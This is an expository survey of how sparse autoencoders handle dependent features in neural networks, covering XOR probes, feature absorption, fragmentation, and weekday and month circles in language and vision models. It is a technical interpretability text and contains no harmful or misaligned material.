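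The proof uses the score, which is the gradient of the log probability density. Suppose that c depends on a and b with some noise, while a and b have no causes among the latent variables. Changing how a behaves affects only a's factor of the density, so only one coordinate of the score changes. Because the map is linear, this change appears in activation space along the readout vector for a, which determines that vector up to scale. Changing how b behaves does the same for b. Changing how c depends on a and b can affect all three coordinates, so the change in activation space is a combination of the three readout vectors, and the one for c is determined only up to added multiples of the other two. A hard intervention on c removes this ambiguity because it makes c independent of a and b.

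Varici and colleagues obtain a stronger result for soft interventions if the influences are sufficiently nonlinear. A variable can then be mixed only with variables that influence both it and everything it influences. This does not help in the example, because a and b both influence c, and c influences no other latent variable, so c can still be mixed with both.

In a network, a researcher can run a simple version of such an experiment by blocking the neuron that computes "both", so that c is always zero. The activation for a French question becomes p + q, and the redefined feature γc + δa + εb becomes δa + εb. As a and b vary, this sum stays constant only if δ and ε are both zero. The researcher can therefore identify c, up to scale and shift, as the only such combination that stays constant when the neuron is blocked. Ahuja and colleagues use the same argument for experiments that fix a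 latent variable at one value, and it also works with their polynomial maps.

The researcher can exclude the redefinition a − δc by also fixing a at 1. Then c equals b, so a − δc varies with b unless δ is zero. Fixing a at 0 doesn't work, because c is then also 0 and a − δc is constant for every δ. The researcher can fix a at 1 without changing the network, by selecting only texts that are questions. For c, selecting texts is not enough to settle how the network works, because a researcher could just as easily sort them by "exactly one", and the result would reflect the chosen labels.

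In simulations with polynomial maps, one experiment per latent variable raised the average correlation with the true variables from 60–80% to at least 95%, including for variables that influenced each other. For pictures of two balls whose positions were the latent variables, fixing each coordinate at one value gave correlations of only 33–43%, and fixing it at five values gave 77–88%. The theory predicts that one value per variable is enough for polynomial maps but not for more general ones.

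Several of the theorems' assumptions conflict with derived features in a trained network. Varici and colleagues assume that every latent variable has its own noise and that every combination of values has positive probability density. A feature that is an exact function of others, such as c = ab, has no noise of its own, and sparse features are exactly zero most of the time. Both linear theorems also require at least as many dimensions as latent variables, which excludes superposition.

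The experiments may be harder to arrange than in the example. Because a and b determine c for every input, a researcher can change c independently only by acting inside the network. The theorems require each experiment to target only one feature, though the researcher need not know in advance which one. Squires and colleagues face the same difficulty in cell biology. Their model assumes that each molecule disrupts a single mechanism, so they suggest keeping only the molecules that are selective enough. Blocking a neuron meets the requirement if that neuron computes only one derived feature, but neurons often respond to several unrelated kinds of input.

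## What sparse autoencoders do with dependent features

Derived features are a problem for sparse autoencoders only if trained networks contain them. In 2024, the interpretability researcher Samuel Marks looked for an unlikely kind, the XOR of two unrelated properties, which is on when exactly one of the two properties is on.

### XORs of unrelated properties

Marks used the language model LLaMA-2-13B and about 3,000 true and false statements about where cities are. Half were negations of the other half, as in "The city of Chicago is not in Madagascar." Marks put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each input then had three properties: whether it began with "Alice", contained "not", and was true. Marks applied linear probes to the layer 14 activation at the final full stop.

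For every pair of properties Marks tried, in this setup and several variations, a linear probe identified their XOR with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on held-out statements. It is hard to see why the model would need to represent whether a statement begins with "Alice" or contains "not", but not both.

If each property only added its own fixed direction, the average activations of the four groups of inputs would form a parallelogram. A linear probe can't separate one pair of opposite corners from the other, so it gets at most three of the four groups right, which is 75% accuracy if the groups are equally large. Near-perfect accuracy therefore requires some part of the activation to depend on both properties together. As in the example of French questions, this part could equally be a direction for inputs with both properties.

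The result does not hold for every model. In a preliminary test on a different model, another researcher's probes scored over 90% on two such properties but at most 75% on their XOR. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, XOR probes scored above 75% only at the last layer and at one stage of training.

The XORs could be useful to the model. Negation reverses a statement's truth, for example, so combining "not" with other properties may help predict the next word. A model might also compute many combinations early on, before the text shows which ones later layers will need.

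But the XORs could equally be by-products. If some of the same attention heads carry both "Alice" and "not", each property may be represented slightly differently when the other is present, and a probe can detect the difference. Or the layer may contain many useful features that each correlate a little with "both", so that a probe can add up the weak signals. Marks considered this last explanation the most likely. Marks also repeated the probes with the model's weights shuffled and concluded that the XORs do not arise by chance. This test is not decisive, because a shuffled network also lacks the useful features that might produce the by-products, and another researcher found readable XORs in small random networks.

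A layer cannot represent every combination of many properties. Like products of properties, XORs roughly double in number with each added property. If all 2ⁿ combinations of values of n properties occur, a theorem by Forster about matrices of plus and minus signs implies that a layer needs roughly 2^(n/2) dimensions for linear probes to read every XOR. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, enough for at most 24 properties. A thousand properties have only 499,500 pairwise XORs, so a layer could represent many of these and few XORs of more properties. This pattern would be consistent with XORs being by-products, since combinations of combinations should be represented more weakly.

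There is also evidence that the XOR directions are small. Code two properties a and b as −1 or 1, so that their product ab represents the XOR, and suppose that

h = αav₁ + βbv₂ + γabv₃

where v₁, v₂ and v₃ are perpendicular directions of length one. If b is always 1 in the training data, a probe for a learns the direction αv₁ + γv₃. On new data with b = −1, its reading is (α² − γ²)a. The probe would be useless if the XOR component were as large as the one for a, but it works if the XOR component is smaller. Marks found that a truth probe trained on "Alice" statements worked well on "Bob" statements, although probes transferred less well from plain to negated ones. The properties "not" and "Alice" were visible along the first and third directions of greatest variance, but their XOR appeared only from the sixth onwards. An SAE trained to reconstruct activations has little to gain from such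 a small component and may leave it out.

### Combinations across layers

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, looked for features in GPT-2 small that combine features of the previous layer. They used 10 million tokens of text and an SAE with 24,576 features for each layer. For each pair of features in adjacent layers, they measured necessity (how often the earlier feature was active when the later one was) and sufficiency (how often the later feature was active when the earlier one was).

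Some later features resembled an AND of two earlier ones. A feature for mentions of Estonia was almost never active unless two features of the previous layer were both active, one for Baltic places and one mainly for Estonian names. Others resembled an OR. A feature for the word "Life" was almost always active when either of two earlier features was, one for organisations with "Life" in their names and one for terms such as "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life". In these examples, the necessity or sufficiency was at least 99.9%.

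Each measure tests only half of the logical relation. High necessity means that both earlier features are active whenever the Estonia feature is, but a true AND also requires the Estonia feature to be active whenever both earlier ones are. Similarly, the "Life" feature might be active when neither earlier feature is.

The evidence is also indirect because these features are in different layers, and they are a problem for the uniqueness theorems only if they share a layer. In GPT-2 small, more than half of the SAE features in each layer had no counterpart in the next layer with a correlation of at least 0.95, and this share rose to 80% in later layers. Balcells and colleagues searched the next SAE's reconstruction error for the missing features and found no sign of them, so these features may have split or merged. Correlation also does not show that one feature helped to compute another. When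 Balcells and colleagues switched off earlier features, the effect on later ones was only weakly related to the correlation.

Nested features such as "Music", "Jazz" and "John Coltrane" in a single SAE are more direct evidence of dependence within a layer. The narrower feature never occurs without the broader one, which is enough to change what an SAE learns even if neither is an exact function of the other.

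### Feature absorption

Suppose a parent feature, "the word begins with S", has atom u, and a child feature, "the word is 'short'", has atom w, where u and w are perpendicular unit vectors. The parent is active whenever the child is.

| Word | Activation | Code with atoms u and w | Code with atoms u and u + w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another word with S | u | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| *short* | u + w | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

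Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly, but the second uses one active atom for *short* instead of two. Its first atom still points in the right direction and is active only on words with S, so it looks like a good detector for the letter. But it is inactive on *short*, because the other atom already includes the parent's contribution.

Shi and colleagues describe a family of SAEs between these two. The decoder atoms are u and w + δu, and the encoder directions are u − δw and w, each followed by a ReLU. The reconstruction is exact for every δ between 0 and 1. On *short*, the code values are 1 − δ and 1, so the penalty falls steadily as δ grows, and training can move gradually from the true dictionary to the absorbing one.

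Fixing every atom's length at one does not prevent this. The penalty for *short* then becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls from 2 to about 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1. That final value is the length of the activation, which is again the lowest possible penalty.

Absorption results from the dependence between the features combined with the reward for sparsity. The linear decoder doesn't cause it, since the error is zero, and neither does the encoder, which computes all of these codes exactly. If the child sometimes occurred alone, the absorbing SAE would wrongly reconstruct w as u + w, and the error would increase its loss.

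*A is for Absorption* (2024), by David Chanin and colleagues, identified this problem in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 language models. They tested features for the first letter of a word. In one SAE for the 2-billion-parameter model, a feature for words starting with S agreed well with a linear probe for the letter (an F1 score of 0.81) but was inactive on *short*. A feature for the word itself was active instead, and its atom had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction. Removing this feature's contribution lowered the model's score for the correct letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6, while removing any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from the atom, which is good evidence that the atom carried the letter information.

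To measure how common absorption is, they first had to account for feature splitting, in which a larger SAE divides one feature among several atoms. They predicted each letter from the best k SAE features and counted a split when adding one more feature raised the F1 score sharply. For example, a second feature helped considerably for L but hardly at all for N. They then measured how often these features missed a word with the letter while another atom supplied the letter's direction. The average rate reached about 0.35 and was higher in wider and sparser SAEs.

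These rates are specific to the task and the procedure. Shi and colleagues point out that the rates depend on three thresholds set by hand and that nobody has estimated how many false positives the method produces. The method also counts only cases in which a single atom accounts for most of the absorption. In the smaller Gemma model, it cannot detect absorption from layer 18 onwards, because the information about the letter has by then moved to a different token.

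### Merging, splitting and nested dictionaries

Narrow SAEs have the opposite problem. An SAE with fewer atoms than features can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing correlated features in one atom, which is known as hedging. In the example, suppose the activations u and u + w are equally common and an SAE without constant terms has a single atom. The atom with the lowest error leans about 32° from u towards w, so it represents neither the letter nor the word. If the two features never occurred together, the best atom would lie along one of them. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, not the sparsity penalty, and requires both too few atoms and correlated features.

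Matryoshka SAEs are designed to prevent absorption by requiring nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own. With the first atom alone, the absorbing SAE reconstructs *short* as zero, with a squared error of 2, while the atom for S would leave an error of 1. This pushes training to keep the parent atom active on the child's inputs. Matryoshka SAEs compare favourably on the absorption test in SAEBench, a benchmark from 2025. But a small nested part may still hedge, because moving its atoms towards w lowers its error further. Shi and colleagues note that the nesting builds a hierarchy into the SAE, so finding one afterwards does not show that the network uses it.

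Splitting can occur without a hierarchy among the true features. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment with points drawn from two overlapping normal distributions in 100 dimensions. For a wide range of penalty weights, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 atoms had a lower total of error and penalty than the best dictionary of two atoms. These data don't fit the assumption of sparse sums, because the variation within each distribution is not sparse. An SAE that finds many specific features has therefore not necessarily found a hierarchy in the network.

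Other evidence suggests that many atoms represent combinations, like the atom u + w. Researchers trained a second, smaller SAE on the 49,152 atoms of an SAE for GPT-2. It explained about 55% of their variance with roughly four active components per atom. But the second SAE was not trained on GPT-2's activations, so this result cannot show whether the network represents the parts separately.

### Absorption as a failure of training

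Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation of absorption in *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use the word for an atom that responds to two or more features, each of which activates the atom when that feature occurs alone.

Suppose two features have perpendicular atoms, and an SAE has two atoms but keeps only the larger reading for each input. If its first encoder direction gives the larger reading for both features, the second atom is never active. With equally common features and equal readings, the best first decoder atom is then the average of the two true atoms, with a squared error of ½ on each feature. Because the second atom has no effect on the reconstruction, training does not adjust it. Small changes to the SAE do not reduce the error, so it is stuck in a local optimum.

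Tang and colleagues prove that such local optima exist for every way of grouping features that an encoder can produce. This helps explain why some atoms never become active and why resetting them during training can help. But their analysis assumes that features almost never occur together, which excludes a child feature that always occurs with its parent. In the failure they describe, training settles on a poor encoder and the decoder that goes with it, which can happen even if the features are independent. In the example with S, by contrast, absorption lowers the penalty without making reconstruction worse, so better training would make it more likely.

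### Fragmented visual concepts

Gaps in a feature's activation are easy to see in an image. Vision models such as DINOv2 divide an image into small patches and compute an activation for each. An SAE feature for grass may be active on some patches of a lawn but not on neighbouring ones, where other atoms are active instead.

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (October 2026) attributes part of this fragmentation to an assumption in the training objective. An SAE's total loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each patch. Minimising it amounts to finding the most probable codes under the assumption that the patches' codes are independent. Shuffling an image's patches does not change the loss, even if it scatters a coherent region across the image. But neighbouring patches usually show the same object, and their activations are more alike than those of distant patches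 throughout the network.

The proposed Spatial-SAE divides each patch's code into a smooth part, computed from the neighbouring patches alone, and a local part, computed from what remains after subtracting the smooth part's reconstruction. Additional penalties favour similar smooth parts and different local parts in neighbouring patches.

It was compared with four ordinary types of SAE on artificial images with known features. For the two TopK versions, it recovered the features better in all 300 settings, and for the ReLU version in about 86%, but reconstruction was worse in all three cases. For the JumpReLU version, which sets readings below a learned threshold to zero, both recovery and reconstruction improved in nearly all settings. On DINOv2, the F1 score of the best TopK feature for each type of object rose from 57.5% to 65.4% of a linear probe's score. Most of the loss in reconstruction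 was in fine detail that varies from patch to patch.

The dependence in this study is between the codes of different activations, not between features within one activation, so it does not contradict the premise that features vary freely. The decoder also remains linear, so the results do not count against h = Az. If each activation had only one sparse code and the encoder could find it, the neighbouring patches would add no information. The improvement suggests that the codes are ambiguous or that the encoder makes mistakes, and that neighbouring patches help with either problem.

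Fragmentation can also occur in text when a description becomes more specific. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tests this using nouns preceded by up to five adjectives. If features added up, the activation for "shovel" in "yellow shovel" would keep the features for a shovel and gain others for yellow. The active features combined this way in artificial data made of known directions, if the SAE was wide enough. But in language models, some of the noun's original features became inactive when a compatible adjective was added.

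A TopK SAE cannot pass this test, because it always uses the same number of atoms and must drop one for each it gains. In other SAEs, the lost features could be due to absorption, where one atom for "yellow shovel" replaces two more general ones. But the network might also represent a shovel differently after the word "yellow", so the lost features could reflect a real change in the network. Bolik and colleagues distinguish features whose readings fall to about zero from those with strongly negative readings, which they interpret as suppressed. This distinction does not settle the question, because an absorbing encoder needs only a reading of zero or less, and how negative the reading is does not affect the reconstruction.

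### Circles of weekdays and months

Some dependent features form a curve. Suppose that an angle θ determines part of the activation, so that

h = cos θ p + sin θ q

where p and q are perpendicular atoms of length one. As in the earlier examples of circles, the activation is linear in cos θ and sin θ but not in θ. These two features are tied by the equation cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, so each determines the other except for its sign. Yet their correlation is zero if all angles are equally common, so a test for correlation would miss the dependence.

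The atoms p and q are also not unique, because measuring the angle from a different starting point rotates them within their plane and leaves every activation unchanged. Since cos θ and sin θ are nearly always both active, sparsity does not single out one rotation, and the data can at most determine the plane.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports circles of this kind in language models. It calls a two-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift turns it into two independent features, or into a mixture of parts that are not active together. A circle is irreducible because every rotation gives another cosine and sine, which still depend on each other.

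Their search started from SAE atoms. They grouped atoms with similar directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and scored how far the result was from reducible. In GPT-2, the groups for days of the week, months and years formed circles in the correct order and ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups. The weekday circle appeared along the group's directions of second and third greatest variance. The direction of greatest variance measured intensity, which also determined the circle's radius, so the overall shape was closer to a cone.

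To find out whether models use the circles, the researchers gave the models questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 had the circles but got only 8 and 10 right, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

They then changed the day directly in the activations of the two larger models. They fitted a linear probe for each day's position on the circle and moved the activation to the position of a different day. They also replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all questions, so that other traces of the original day could not affect the answer. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation with the other day's activation. When they tried positions inside and outside the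 circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

The plane found with the SAE worked nearly as well as a probe fitted directly to the same layer. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, moving the day within this plane made the new answer score 2.01 higher than the original on average, compared with 2.58 for the probe. In layer 6, the plane from layer 8 still gave a difference of 2.32, while the probe from layer 8 had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the plane encodes the day in these tasks. But the experiment set the rest of the activation to its average, so it shows that the circle is sufficient, not that the model normally relies on it alone.

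A causal role also does not establish that the model has a single circular feature. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* argues that a network can also produce a circle by compressing ordinary one-dimensional features. Suppose there are seven on-off features, one for each day, with atoms evenly spaced around a circle. Only one is active at a time, so the activations are the same seven points that the cosine and sine produce. A network could arrive at this order because neighbouring days occur in similar contexts. The activation is linear in the seven on-off features and also in the cosine and sine, and an intervention that moves it from one point to another has the same effect under either description.

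The definition of irreducibility does not settle the matter either. Seven on-off features, one for each day of the week, count as a mixture if their atoms are perpendicular but not if the atoms lie on a circle, because nearly every projection is then active for most of the days. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are purely statistical.

Times between two days could help test whether the model uses separate day features or a continuous angle. If the model represented a time halfway between two days by activating both day features at half strength, the activation would lie on the straight line between them, at about 90% of the circle's radius. If it used a continuous angle, the activation would stay on the circle. Engels and colleagues' plots show "very early on Monday" towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, as expected, but they did not compare these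 two predictions.

Under either description, these features violate the assumption that each feature has one dimension and varies independently of the others. The assumption of a linear decoder still holds. Engels and colleagues call these features linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace.

### Many atoms for one curve

An SAE could represent a circle with just three atoms, the fewest that can cover the plane when codes are nonnegative, as they usually are. But the training objective rewards using more. The table shows the results for atoms of length one spaced evenly around a circle of radius one, with all angles equally common.

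| Number of atoms | Average penalty for exact reconstruction | Average squared error with one active atom |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.65 | 29% |
| 4 | 1.27 | 18% |
| 8 | 1.05 | 5% |
| 16 | 1.01 | 1.3% |

Exact reconstruction uses the two atoms on either side of the activation. As the atoms get closer together, the penalty approaches its minimum of 1, and the error from using only one atom also falls. For the seven days alone, an SAE needs only one atom per day to reconstruct every activation exactly with the minimum penalty. Learning the two features that describe the whole circle would therefore not reduce its loss.

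In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined how SAEs represent such curves and curved surfaces, which they call manifolds. An SAE *captures* a manifold if a small, fixed group of atoms spans the subspace that contains it. It *shatters* the manifold if separate atoms cover different regions. *Dilution* is a mixture of the two, in which many partly redundant atoms are active in overlapping regions.

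They prove that capture is possible with a linear decoder. Suppose the manifold lies in a k-dimensional subspace spanned by k dictionary atoms, and every pair of atoms has a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value. If the reconstruction error is small, an ideal sparse search will represent the whole manifold with these k atoms. For a circle, k = 2, so the similarity must be below one third. The eight or sixteen atoms in the table are much more similar than that, so an SAE that uses them does not meet the condition. The theorem also covers only an ideal search, not an ordinary encoder.

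The number of active atoms affects what an SAE finds in the same data. In artificial data with 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals, TopK SAEs came closest to capture when they used about four atoms per input. When they used fewer atoms, unrelated groups of atoms shared the manifolds, and using more led to dilution.

To see which pattern occurs in a real model, Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They used texts that varied along a single property, such as a temperature, a colour or a year. For each manifold, they added atoms one at a time, always choosing the atom that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of atoms exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, so none of the SAEs had captured it with a compact group. When the texts varied by year, many SAEs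 had some atoms that were active for years with the same last digit and others that responded to the decade.

Moving the activation from one value to the next, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's output smoothly. This suggests that the arrangement of the values along a curve affects the model's output, but a single SAE atom covers only part of that curve. Increasing one atom's value may therefore push the activation off the curve instead of along it. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this contributes to the poor results of some attempts to steer models with individual SAE features, and that the many possible ways to cover a curve with atoms contribute to differences between training runs.

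The encoder can make the problem worse. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each type of encoder suits a particular arrangement of features. A ReLU atom is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a feature only if such a boundary separates that feature from the others. A TopK encoder compares readings and can separate features by their angle, but it uses the same number of atoms for every input, even if some features need one dimension and others need several. In the paper's experiments, SAEs failed to recover features that did not fit their encoders' assumptions, and an encoder designed for such features recovered some that the others had missed.

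Hindupur and colleagues cite the weekday circle as a feature that flat boundaries cannot separate, but whether they can depends on how intensity varies. If all seven points have the same radius, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest. If the radius varies by a factor of more than about 1.6 within the plane, a strong Tuesday or Sunday can lie farther along Monday's direction than a weak Monday, and no straight line separates Monday from the other days. But the circles Engels and colleagues found were closer to cones, with intensity as a third dimension. On a cone, a flat boundary through the tip can separate each day from the others at every intensity. The encoder does have limits, but they are probably not the main reason SAEs use so many atoms for weekdays.

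If the atoms divide up a manifold, one can try to regroup them afterwards. Engels and colleagues grouped atoms by the similarity of their directions, but Bhalla and colleagues found that this worked poorly for days, colours and temperatures. Atoms that together span a subspace may be almost perpendicular, and atoms at opposite ends of a curve may point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues had more success with a statistical model of which atoms are active together. Atoms that jointly capture a manifold tend to be active on the same inputs, while atoms that cover separate regions of it tend to be active on different inputs, so a strong association, whether positive or negative, indicates a group.

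This method recovered the known manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a new one that seems to represent how uncertain scientific measurements are. But Bhalla and colleagues consider it a workaround, because many atoms respond to more than one manifold and blur the boundaries between groups.
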